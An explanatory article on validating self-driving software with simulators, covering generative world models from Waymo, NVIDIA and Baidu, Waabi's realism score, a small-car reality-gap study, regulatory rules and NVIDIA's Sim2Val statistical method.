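Small disturbances can decide whether a policy passes a turn. In HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. Most policies passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance made three policies fail 18% to 32% of the turns they otherwise passed, depending on policy and direction. Shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. A simulated car that steers slightly differently from the real one could therefore change the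 outcome of many turns, even if the simulator's images were flawless.

A policy that does well in all three simulators is less likely to be exploiting a quirk of one of them. But comparing them can't reveal weaknesses that all three share, and none of these studies drove the same policies on real roads. NVIDIA has compared paired real and simulated drives of a single policy, and *Sim2Val* (2025) reports correlations above 0.9 on two measures, including the closest distance to another vehicle. That is encouraging for estimating how one policy drives, but it doesn't show that AlpaSim would rank KE:SAI's policy and Alpamayo in the same order as tests on real roads would.

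## The Waymo World Model: simulation by a generative video model

A generative video model can simulate a flood on a road that was dry when it was filmed, which AlpaSim can't do because a reconstructed street contains only what a car once filmed. The model learns from very large amounts of footage how scenes look and change, then produces new footage, including of events that no fleet has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model, which its engineers adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model.

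Waymo's announcement consists mostly of demonstration videos. NVIDIA has published far more detail about OmniDreams, the video model that can replace AlpaSim's renderer, so OmniDreams is the better example of how such a simulator works.

### Half a second at a time

As *NVIDIA OmniDreams* explains, a run begins with one real frame from each camera and a written description of the weather, the light and the surroundings. The loop then has four steps:

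1. The policy plans a path from the latest images.
2. AlpaSim moves the ego vehicle along the path and makes a schematic drawing of each camera's new view, with lane markings as lines and vehicles as boxes.
3. The video model starts from random noise and turns it, in two passes, into frames that fit the drawing, the description and the frames before them.
4. AlpaSim passes the frames to the policy.

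The four-camera version generates 16 frames per camera in one 0.53-second block. AlpaSim has to set every road user's path before the block begins, so a policy that could replan ten times a second does so less than twice a second. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7.4 metres between plans. The simulated car can therefore react later than the real one would, which increases the number of false alarms.

The model's input also includes about one second of its own recent frames, plus the first frame of the run. This limited memory is one reason objects can change. If a red van disappears behind a lorry for three seconds, AlpaSim still has its position, so a van reappears in the right place. But the model has little record of the van's colour and may draw it white.

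### Waymo's three controls, lidar and long scenes

Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways. With *driving action control*, they choose how the ego vehicle moves, and the model generates what its sensors would pick up. Waymo gives the example of testing whether a car that gave way in a recorded drive could safely have gone first. *Scene layout control* lets them set the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. With *language control*, they use text prompts to change the weather or time of day, or to generate a whole scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

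Waymo's software uses both cameras and lidar, so the simulated data for the two has to agree. If the generated image shows a cyclist 15 metres away and the generated lidar data shows the cyclist at 18 metres, the software faces a conflict that real sensors would rarely produce. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to produce the 3D output of its own sensors. Waymo can check generated scans of cars and kerbs against its own recordings, but it probably has no real scan to compare with the elephant in one of its demonstrations.

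Long scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane, need more computing, and it is harder to keep their quality stable. Waymo says that a more efficient variant of the model can simulate them with a "dramatic reduction in compute" while staying highly realistic, but the company gives no figures for speed, hardware or quality.

NVIDIA's measurements show that video quality can decay quickly. They use FVD, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos as FID does for single images (lower is better). Over a 20-second run, OmniDreams' FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even after extra training to reduce the decay. Without that training, FVD in the last five seconds was 409.2. NVIDIA describes the improved model's quality as decent even after minutes.

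### What the model makes up

Waymo's demonstrations include tornadoes, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Such scenes are useful for finding faults, and for that purpose it matters little that the events never happened.

Video models also keep their realism when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. NVIDIA replayed the same drives through OmniDreams and through NuRec, AlpaSim's usual renderer. Near the recorded path, the two had similar FVD scores. Farther away, NuRec's images got much worse, while OmniDreams' remained fairly stable.

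But FVD measures how realistic a video looks, not whether it matches a particular place. If the car turns into a side street that the first frame doesn't show, a model without a map generates a street that may look convincing but have one lane where the real street has two. That does no harm in a general test of driving skill, but it means the simulation can't show what the software would do at that junction.

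The images may also fail to match the car's movement. *BirdDreams*, a newer model from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, generates video for a path given in metres. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) estimated the path from the generated video and compared it with the path estimated from the real recording. The two were 3.8 metres apart on average on one dataset and 3.4 on another, against 5.9 and 5.4 metres for a comparable model without BirdDreams' additions. Some of this gap is measurement error, and much of it may lie along the road rather than across it. But a sideways error of that size would be a full lane's width, so the policy would be steering by images of the wrong lane.

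### Who moves the other cars

AlpaSim supplies boxes, either from the recording or from a separate traffic model, and the OmniDreams video model draws vehicles where the boxes are. When the boxes come from the recording, the other cars don't react to anything. A second version of OmniDreams, trained with some of the moving boxes missing, can generate plausible movements by itself. NVIDIA built this version for unusual objects that a tester paints into the first frame.

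BirdDreams generates two videos together without needing boxes. One is the camera view and the other is a simple map-like view from above, and each influences the other at every step. The view from above makes it easier to learn how vehicles move, because no car blocks the view of another and a given distance always covers the same number of pixels. In one demonstration, the ego vehicle cuts into a lane and the car behind slows down, though nobody programmed it to.

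To judge such reactions, Seo and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of videos with the same start and the same departure from the recorded drive. One video came from BirdDreams and the other from a version of OmniDreams that also generated the traffic. Both models received the true road layout, because BirdDreams may otherwise generate roads that differ from the map. The raters found BirdDreams' traffic more realistic in 57% of 375 comparisons and the other model's in 24%, and called the rest ties.

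The raters also marked what was wrong with the video they liked less.

| Fault, as a share of all comparisons | OmniDreams version | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as teleporting or vanishing | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

These shares make the model that won more often look better, because raters could mark a fault only in the losing video. When BirdDreams lost, raters said in nearly half of the cases that its cars failed to react. When the other model lost, they said so in a third. BirdDreams' advantage is therefore clearest in motion that obeys physics and obvious driving rules, and less clear in how cars react.

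The same starting scene can also lead to different outcomes. When Seo and colleagues changed only the random noise, one run ended in a collision and the other didn't. Real traffic is unpredictable too, so this is reasonable for a simulator, but testers then have to run each scene many times and need to know whether the share of runs that end in a collision matches the real share. Nobody has measured whether they match for BirdDreams.

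Baidu, which runs the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go, announced its own world model, Apollo World, on November 3, 2026. All that is known about it comes from Baidu. According to DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a Chinese column on the launch, each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian is an AI agent that makes its own decisions. The system generates camera and lidar data together and can simulate a whole taxi trip, from accepting the order to dropping off the passenger.

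Baidu also proposed criteria for judging world models, listed in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026). By these criteria, a world model must predict forwards in time and respond to actions, and the better ones are physically accurate, stable over long runs and fast. Physical accuracy includes whether abilities learned in the simulation carry over to the road. Baidu has not published any measurement of this for Apollo World.

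### Speed, and agreement with real driving

On one of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, OmniDreams takes 118 milliseconds to generate eight frames for a single camera, or 15 milliseconds per image. The four-camera version takes 1,289 milliseconds to generate 64 images, or 20 milliseconds each, the same as the illustrative rate in the opening section. Because it generates 30 frames per simulated second instead of 10, each simulated second with four cameras takes 2.4 GPU-seconds, not counting the policy's computing. A test of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds would take about 13 GPU-hours for the images alone. Spreading the work over 16 GPUs makes the simulator faster than real time but raises the total compute to 4.5 GPU-seconds per simulated second. NVIDIA acknowledges that video generation needs much more computing than rendering a reconstruction.

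Reaching these speeds lowers quality somewhat. The fast version uses a lighter decoder (the component that turns the model's compressed output into images), and its FVD of 45.4 is worse than that of all three training stages. NVIDIA's online summary concludes that making the model fast did not make it worse, but it cites the FVD of a version with the original decoder, which was 24.8, the best of the three stages. The score of an object detector run on the images falls less, from 0.400 with the original decoder to 0.376 with the lighter one.

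Baidu says that Apollo World simulates up to 100,000 km a day. That is about the daily distance of the hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's example, which would need 12.5 years to cover the required miles. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the head of Baidu's world-model team puts the company's road testing before each release at over 700,000 km. At 100,000 km a day, Apollo World would take about a week to match that. Baidu doesn't say how many GPUs it would need.

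| Simulator | What moves the other traffic | Published speed | Published comparison with real driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | The model, or a layout set by engineers (company statement) | None | None |
| OmniDreams | Recording or separate traffic model | 15 to 20 ms per image on one GPU | None; same ranking of four policies as NuRec |
| BirdDreams | The video model | None | None; human raters preferred it to one rival |
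| Apollo World | Separate AI agents (company statement) | Up to 100,000 km a day, hardware unknown (company statement) | None |

Four policies drove 501 scenes, once with NuRec's images and once with OmniDreams', and their order by total incidents was the same. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. However, three of the four policies are the same network, Alpamayo 1.5, with four cameras, two cameras and one. The network drove better with more cameras in both simulators, which is an easy result to reproduce. NVIDIA also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec's images are best. This makes NuRec a fairer stand-in for reality, but it leaves out the region where a video model is supposed to be most useful. Because the traffic was the same in both simulators, the comparison tests the images but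 not how traffic reacts to the car.

### The dispute over validation

Two long-standing critics of the industry, both quoted in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, doubt that such simulators can support claims about safety. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and predicts that it will lead to deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of AI in machines, asks: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

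Cummings' objection is about circularity, which Aljalbout and colleagues also identified as a weakness of training and testing a policy in the same simulator. If a video model tends to generate pedestrians who stop at the kerb, a policy can learn not to slow down for them and still pass. More simulation with the same model can't expose the error, but encounters with a few real pedestrians would. This is a sound argument against validating a generator with its own output, but it's less clear whether it applies to Waymo. Waymo says that Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, and the company has its own recordings to check the results against. It hasn't published how it makes that check.

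Koopman's question can be answered for some scenes. Waymo could give the model the first second of a recorded drive and the car's actual movements, then compare the model's output with what the sensors recorded. A close match would be evidence that the model generates accurate images and lidar in ordinary traffic. The recording can't be used to check a simulation in which Waymo's car goes first instead of giving way, because the other driver never had to react to that. For a tornado, Waymo has nothing to compare. Waymo therefore has the least ground truth for the scenes it presents as the main benefit of its model.

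Waymo replied with its road record. Over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers, and a thirteenth as many that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence that the whole operation, including the simulation, road tests and limits on where the cars drive, has worked well so far, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles when it announced the model, so the 127 million came earlier, and the company hasn't said how much it was using the model by then.

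Waymo also told Axios that, by its internal benchmarks, the model "embodies the highest level of realism to date". Without the benchmarks, outsiders can't tell what the model was compared with, or whether realism means that the images look convincing or that the software drives as it would on a real road. Waabi, by contrast, publishes a realism score from paired tests.

### The recalls of 2026

One of Waymo's demonstration videos from February shows a suburban cul-de-sac under standing water, with furniture floating in it. On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026). No one was hurt.

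Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them drive onto a flooded roadway. By the day of the accident, it had already used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of floods. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

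The regulator's documents don't mention simulation, so they don't show whether the simulated flood failed to prepare the car for the real one. Waymo may never have simulated a flooded 40 mph road, which is a different scene from a cul-de-sac. It may have simulated one and seen the software stop. Or the simulated car may have driven on without anyone counting that as a failure. The last possibility matters because the real car detected the water, and the fault lay in what it did next. If a simulator's vehicle model doesn't include the effects of deep water, the simulated car will drive through a flood, and the test would produce false confidence even if the images were perfect.

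The June recall concerned a much more common hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix between April 11 and 19 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational fixes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began resuming freeway trips on June 25 with new software.

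According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. To expose the first fault, a simulator must produce signs and cones that look real to the car's perception system. To expose the second, it must combine a closed lane with another hazard that the car could avoid by moving towards that lane. The software could pass separate tests of closed lanes and freeway hazards and still have this second fault.

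Road testing can easily miss it too. Waymo's mileage totals for February and June imply about half a million driverless miles a day, so six events in nine days is about one per 700,000 miles, or 1.2 million km. If such events were spread evenly, a 700,000 km road test like Baidu's would have a 55% chance of encountering none. They actually cluster at particular closures, so a test is even more likely to miss them. Construction zones are familiar, but the combinations that the software can't handle are rare per mile, and a list of exotic scenes might not include them.

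The problem continued after the June software. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department said three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a remedy.

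This sequence is more informative about Waymo's testing than the first recall was. By June, the company knew exactly which kind of scene to test, and it was confident enough in the repair to return to the freeways. Whatever tests it ran did not predict the November failures. Those tests may have been simulated, on the road or both, and the new closures may have differed from the old ones in ways that matter to the software. To find out whether the simulator was wrong, an outsider would need to compare Waymo's simulated runs of such closures from before November with what the cars did near Burlingame.

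## Waabi World and a Munich study: the same scenes driven in simulation and in reality

Waabi, the self-driving truck company that built UniSim, uses paired tests to score how closely its simulator, Waabi World, matches its trucks' real drives. A group in Munich has run paired tests with a small car in a lab and released far more detail about its methods and results than Waabi has.

An easier check is to compare the number of hard brakes and near misses in all real drives with the number in all simulated ones. Raquel Urtasun, who founded and runs Waabi, explains in *Simulator realism* (2025) that this can mislead, because the totals can match even when the causes differ. For example, a truck might brake hard for no good reason both in simulation and on the road. In simulation, its software might detect pedestrians who aren't there in crowded scenes, while on the road it brakes for scraps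 of tyre on a highway.

The simulated and real totals could then match exactly even if the simulator predicted none of the real hard brakes, and only a scene-by-scene comparison would reveal this. Fixing the pedestrian detector would remove all the hard brakes in simulation without preventing any on the road.

### How Waabi repeats a drive

Waabi's trucks record camera, lidar and radar data as they drive, along with the internal state of the driving software. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi rebuilds a recorded scene as a digital twin, including the other road users, the weather, the light and the state of the road surface. It then starts the simulator from a chosen moment in the recording.

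From that moment the simulation runs in a closed loop. The software release that drove the real truck receives simulated sensor data and returns steering and acceleration commands, the simulator moves the virtual truck, and the other road users react to it. Waabi World also models gear changes and the time the onboard computer needs to process each sensor's data. Most of the simulators described so far leave out that processing delay.

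The run ends after about 20 seconds, because no simulator can reproduce the interactions of real traffic for much longer. Waabi then compares the virtual truck's path with the real one's. A good match is limited evidence, because each run begins from an exact copy of reality and small differences have only 20 seconds to build up, whereas a truck on a real trip drives for hours.

### What 99.7% is a percentage of

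Urtasun gives this formula:

$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

In March 2025 Waabi announced a score of 99.7%, so the average relative distance is 0.3%. Waabi did not define in the announcement what the distance is relative to. Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck travelling at 30 metres per second advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict positions to within 10 centimetres. That is 0.33% of 30 metres, which suggests that Waabi divides by the distance driven.

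If so, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds would be off by 1.8 metres on average. The gap starts at zero, so if it grew steadily it would reach 3.6 metres by the end of the run. The score combines errors along the road and sideways in one number, although sideways errors matter more. Along the road, 1.8 metres is a timing error of 0.06 seconds, which is usually harmless. The same error sideways would put the truck well into the next lane, because a truck is about 2.6 metres wide and has roughly half a metre to spare on each side of a 3.7-metre lane.

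A score of 99.7% may also be easy to reach on a quiet highway. If the real truck holds 30 metres per second and the simulated one drives 0.1 metres per second faster, the gap is always 0.33% of the distance driven, and the score is 99.7%. A program with no sensors or traffic that kept the truck at its starting speed could do as well on such a stretch. NAVSIM's developers tested a constant-speed car and removed the scenes it handled well, but Waabi gives no such baseline.

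The average can also hide the kind of event Urtasun uses to argue for paired tests. Suppose a real truck brakes from 30 to 24 metres per second for a phantom obstacle halfway through a 20-second scene, while the simulated truck continues at 30. They end 54 metres apart, but the scene still scores 97% or 98%, depending on how Waabi averages. If one scene in twenty went wrong like this and the others scored 99.8%, the overall score would still round to 99.7%.

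Waabi has shown five scenes with their scores. The last column applies the distance-driven reading to a 600-metre run.

| Manoeuvre | Score | Average gap, if relative to distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to give a vehicle on the shoulder space, then returning | 99.8% | 1.2 m |
| Letting other vehicles merge | 99.7% | 1.8 m |
| Changing lanes to take an exit ramp | 99.3% | 4.2 m |
| Changing lanes to make room for merging traffic | 99.3% | 4.2 m |
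| Changing lanes because of a slow truck, then returning | 99.0% | 6.0 m |

These five average 99.4%, which is twice the error implied by the headline figure. The scenes Waabi has not shown must therefore score higher on average, perhaps because many are plain highway driving. TTNews reports that Waabi ran "many thousands" of snippets, including lane changes, hard braking and oncoming traffic, but neither the exact number nor the mix is public. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, called the match a strong result and added, "Without technical details, its significance is unclear."

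Even interpreted generously, the score is weak evidence of how simulated traffic responds to unusual driving, because log replay would work nearly as well when the virtual truck stays close to the real truck's path.

Urtasun told Tech Brew that if the match holds across enough situations that reflect reality, "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". That conclusion holds only if the tests include dangerous situations, which Waabi's trucks seldom meet. The company planned to use the score as part of its evidence for removing the human from the cab in 2025. In September 2026 its chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said the trucks would be deployed across the southern US by 2027, once Volvo had completed its technical validation (Nichols (2026), in *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*).

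### A small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked at a much smaller scale than Waabi but could repeat the same real scene, which Waabi can't. They used a Donkey Car, a remote-control car with a camera and a depth sensor that works like a short-range lidar. It drove round a 4-by-4-metre indoor track with static obstacles while wall-mounted cameras tracked its position to within a millimetre.

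They tested two kinds of driving software. One was an end-to-end policy, a network that they had trained on about 180,000 real camera images, some of them mirrored copies, to keep to the lane and steer around obstacles. The other was a modular system that found obstacles by grouping lidar points, planned a path around them and followed it with a conventional controller. Each drove in four settings:

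- In *software-in-the-loop* testing, a game-engine simulator supplied both the sensor data and the car's motion.
- In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car moved round the room, but the software received simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- In *mixed reality*, the real car used its real sensors, and the simulator added virtual obstacles to the camera images and depth readings.
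- In the real setting, the car, sensors and obstacles were all physical.

The software ran on the same workstation in every setting, so differences in computing delay can't explain the results. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track. The easy layout had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard one had an obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The new room had a different track and floor, neither of which was in the camera network's training data.

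| Software and track | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

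The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the fully simulated car in 5 of 29. With so few runs, these totals are not clearly different. But the simulated car never failed on any combination of software and track where the real car did. Urtasun used an illustration to make her argument about totals, and these results are a measured example of it.

The fully simulated tests also ranked the two systems incorrectly. On the hard track, the modular system never failed in simulation and the end-to-end policy always did, but in reality the end-to-end policy never failed and the modular system failed half the time. In the new room, the two systems tied in simulation, but in reality the end-to-end policy failed every run.

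Path comparisons gave similar results. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end policy on the hard track, the simulated and real paths were 3.25 metres apart, nearly the width of the track, partly because the simulated car went off the track less than halfway round. In mixed reality the distance was 0.30 metres.

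### Which part of the simulation was wrong

The simulated car moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, the real car covered 2.87 metres and the simulated car went 0.87 metres farther. The reported speeds are hard to reconcile with these distances, since the simulated car's average speed is lower. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car turned with a radius of 0.98 metres both ways, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. Real steering mechanisms are rarely symmetrical, and the simulator's developers had probably adjusted their model using right turns. Braking matched more closely, with the simulated car stopping 2 centimetres shorter than the real car's 18.

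Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes nearly all of these errors because it uses the motion of a real car. On predefined routes, its paths were within about a centimetre of the fully real ones, compared with up to 38 centimetres in pure simulation. The end-to-end policy still failed all five runs on the hard track, and its path was slightly further from the real one than in pure simulation, so the simulated motion did not cause the failures.

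The images were the more likely cause. Simulated camera images of the obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to real ones, on a scale where identical images score 1. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, as expected, since most of their pixels are real. The depth sensor's average error was 11 centimetres in simulation and 4 in mixed reality.

Lambertenghi and colleagues isolated the cause for the modular system by skipping its lidar processing and giving the planner the exact obstacle positions. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard track, where it had failed four with its own perception. The simulated car also completed all eight, and the gap between its path and the real car's fell from 1.37 metres to 25 centimetres. So the faulty motion model did little harm once the planner had exact positions, probably because the controller keeps correcting the car's course. A planner benchmark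 with perfect positions, such as nuPlan, would not have revealed any fault in this system.

The end-to-end policy's success in the simulated new room is harder to explain. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the change of surroundings that disrupted the policy when it used the real camera. They may be right, but they did not test this. The policy failed on simulated images of the familiar room, so it may have succeeded in the new one because the track was easier.

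Repeated runs also show a limit of paired tests. On the hard track, the modular system failed in half of its identical real runs. Now suppose a perfect simulator reproduces a scene in which the software fails with probability *p*. One real run and one simulated run then give the same verdict with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For *p* = 0.5, the expected agreement is 50%, so even a perfect simulator's result would differ from the real one half the time. For *p* = 0.01, it is 98%. Each scene on a public road happens only once, so a developer who finds a mismatch in a close call can't tell whether the simulator was wrong or the truck avoided a crash by chance.

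The small number of runs also weakens some of the comparisons. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as four failures to none in eight runs each would occur about 8% of the time. The end-to-end result on the hard track, five failures in simulation and none in reality, is much firmer. The opposite result in the new room rests on only three runs in each setting.

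### From a toy car to a truck

The software-in-the-loop tests needed little computing. On a consumer graphics card, a simulator frame took about 12.5 milliseconds and the end-to-end network about 15, so at 20 frames a second each simulated second took roughly 0.55 seconds of workstation time. The other three settings can't run faster than real time, because a physical car has to move. The study's 311 tests took over 185 hours, though some involved only three seconds of driving. Waabi has given no comparable figures for its paired runs.

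The car drove at walking pace or slower among obstacles that never moved, so the results don't cover driving in traffic. Its sensor had a range of 5 metres. A small car also lacks a truck's suspension and shifting load, so errors in the motion model might matter more at full size. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap for the camera network. They expect similar problems with full-sized vehicles and industrial simulators, though of a different size. The percentages therefore don't transfer to the road, but simulators of full-sized vehicles can probably also be too harsh on one system and too lenient on another.

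Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a real, full-size truck driving on a test track while Waabi World alters its lidar and camera data to add aggressive drivers, distracted pedestrians or construction zones. This keeps the real truck's brakes, weight and computer in the test and makes dangerous scenes possible without endangering anyone. The simulator still determines how the added road users behave.

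Placing virtual objects accurately gets harder with distance. In the Munich lab, the outline of a single virtual obstacle overlapped the real one's by 90% at 1.2 metres and 68% at 1.6 metres. With two obstacles side by side, overlap at 1.6 metres was 29%, because both stood near the edge of the image. A truck at highway speed needs to detect obstacles hundreds of metres ahead, where a tiny error in the camera's assumed angle moves a virtual pedestrian into another lane.

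Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest running early tests in pure simulation, then replaying the failures with a real car in mixed reality. Replaying them would have exposed the false alarms, such as the end-to-end policy's five simulated failures on the hard track. It would have missed the modular system's lidar fault, because that system never failed in simulation. To catch such faults, testers would also have to rerun some of the scenes that the software passed, particularly those it passed narrowly.

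### What 235 other studies measured

Paired tests are less rare in research than the attention to Waabi's score might suggest. In their 2026 mapping study, also from Munich, Lambertenghi and colleagues classed 132 of 235 studies as comparing simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. Many of these, though, compare sensor data or a single component, not a whole drive. Only 55 studies used a reference that was real throughout, from the scene and sensors to the vehicle's controls.

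Of the 235 studies, 179 propose a way to reduce the sim-to-real gap, and 56 only measure it. Fifteen of the 179 offer no substantive evaluation of whether their method worked. The mapping sorts reported measures into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measures from more than one family. Nine of those cover at least three families, and three cover all four.

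Reporting a single family of measures is a problem because better images may not change the driving, while a small timing error that image measures would miss can determine whether a car stops short of a pedestrian. Even the 61 studies may list several measures without tracing how an error in the sensor data changes the driving and then the test result. The mapping does not show how many do.

The figures cover peer-reviewed work published since 2018, so they leave out company reports such as Waabi's. Both kinds of work are difficult for outsiders to check, since 188 of the studies released no code, data or other test material.

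Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies on failures that transfer only partly, including a 2023 study by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella that compared lane-keeping software on a small physical car and on its digital twin. Researchers often use small cars for this question because crashing one costs little. Full-sized vehicles appear in 76 of the mapped studies, most often in work on vehicle dynamics (28 studies) and on how realistically the driving system under test behaves (19).

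### When two simulators disagree

A developer without a real car for comparison might run the software in a second simulator instead. The mapping cites several studies in which the same driver-assistance software gave different results in different simulators, and the simulated results also differed from reality. One of these studies, by Borg and colleagues in 2020, repeated its tests in two industrial-grade simulators, so the problem isn't confined to research tools. The turn tests in AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey showed similar disagreement among simulators that all reconstruct real streets.

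When two simulators disagree about a scene, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both may be wrong. If each simulator misses 30% of the failures that would occur on the road and their errors are independent, both will miss the same failure only 9% of the time. But if they miss the same failures, because they share a traffic model or were built from the same recordings, the second simulator adds nothing and 30% of failures still go undetected.

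Some methods use several simulators at once. Digital siblings combines the failure predictions of two simulators, and its developers checked the result against a digital twin of a small car, which is itself a simulation. MultiSim searches for scenes that cause failures across simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that neither study shows that agreement between simulators implies agreement with a physical test.

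### What approval rules ask for

Regulators have begun to say when simulated tests may count as evidence. In 2023, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules published guidelines on validating automated driving, known as NATM. They recommend that manufacturers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any use of the simulator beyond the scenes they compared. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that the simulation tools they use for validation are credible.

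The weakness of Waabi's score is that a 99.7% match on recorded highway scenes is evidence only for similar scenes. Under the requirement to justify extrapolation, to use the simulator for a jackknifed trailer in fog, Waabi would have to argue separately that the match holds there, perhaps with track tests.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety but does not approve them, has a narrower procedure. Its 2026 virtual-testing protocol combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests and permits idealised perception. This is reasonable for rating how a car brakes and steers once it has detected an obstacle. But the modular system in Munich would have done perfectly in simulation with idealised perception and then failed half its real runs on the hard track.

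Urtasun wants developers to go further than these rules by publishing their realism scores. She told Axios that a simulator's realism should be proven before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Other companies have not published a comparable number. Published scores would let outsiders compare claims if everyone used the same definition, but Waabi's is incomplete.

A single average would still be a poor basis for approval. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting every combination of simulated and real verdicts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 paired scenes:

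| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 970 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 10 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 98% of the scenes, but the simulator missed 5 of the 15 real failures, and 15 of the 25 failures it reported were false alarms. A regulator would care most about the missed failures, while an engineering team would spend much of its time on the false alarms. A score like Waabi's provides neither number, because it measures the distance between the simulated and real paths, not whether either drive was safe.

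Such a table would also need a date and a software version. According to the mapping, retraining the software, replacing a sensor model or updating the simulator can make earlier comparisons obsolete for some claims. Waabi still cited its March 2025 score to Axios in February 2026, without saying whether it had repeated the tests with newer software.

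## Sim2Val: combining a few real drives with many simulated ones

Waabi uses paired drives to grade its simulator. NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* uses them to estimate how a driving policy performs on real roads, with fewer real drives than usual. It bases the estimate on the real drives rather than the simulator's average, and uses the simulator only to correct for how typical the scenes in those drives were.

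### How a wrong simulator can still help

Suppose a company wants to know how much room its car leaves to the nearest vehicle at intersections. The average over ten real drives is 9 metres, but those few scenes may have been unusually crowded. The company reruns the same ten scenes in its simulator and gets an average of 11 metres, then simulates 1,000 other intersection scenes and gets 12.

The simulated average is 2 metres too high on the ten scenes. The simulation also indicates that those scenes were 1 metre tighter than usual, and the error doesn't affect that comparison because it raises both simulated averages. If the company counts 80% of the difference between them, its estimate is 9 + 0.8 × (12 − 11), or 9.8 metres. If the simulator's results were 20 metres too high, the averages would be 29 and 30, and the estimate would be the same.

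Statisticians call this technique *control variates*. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes an earlier use that sped up the testing of automated vehicles about tenfold, but those tests were themselves simulated. In *Sim2Val* the estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i + \beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right)$$

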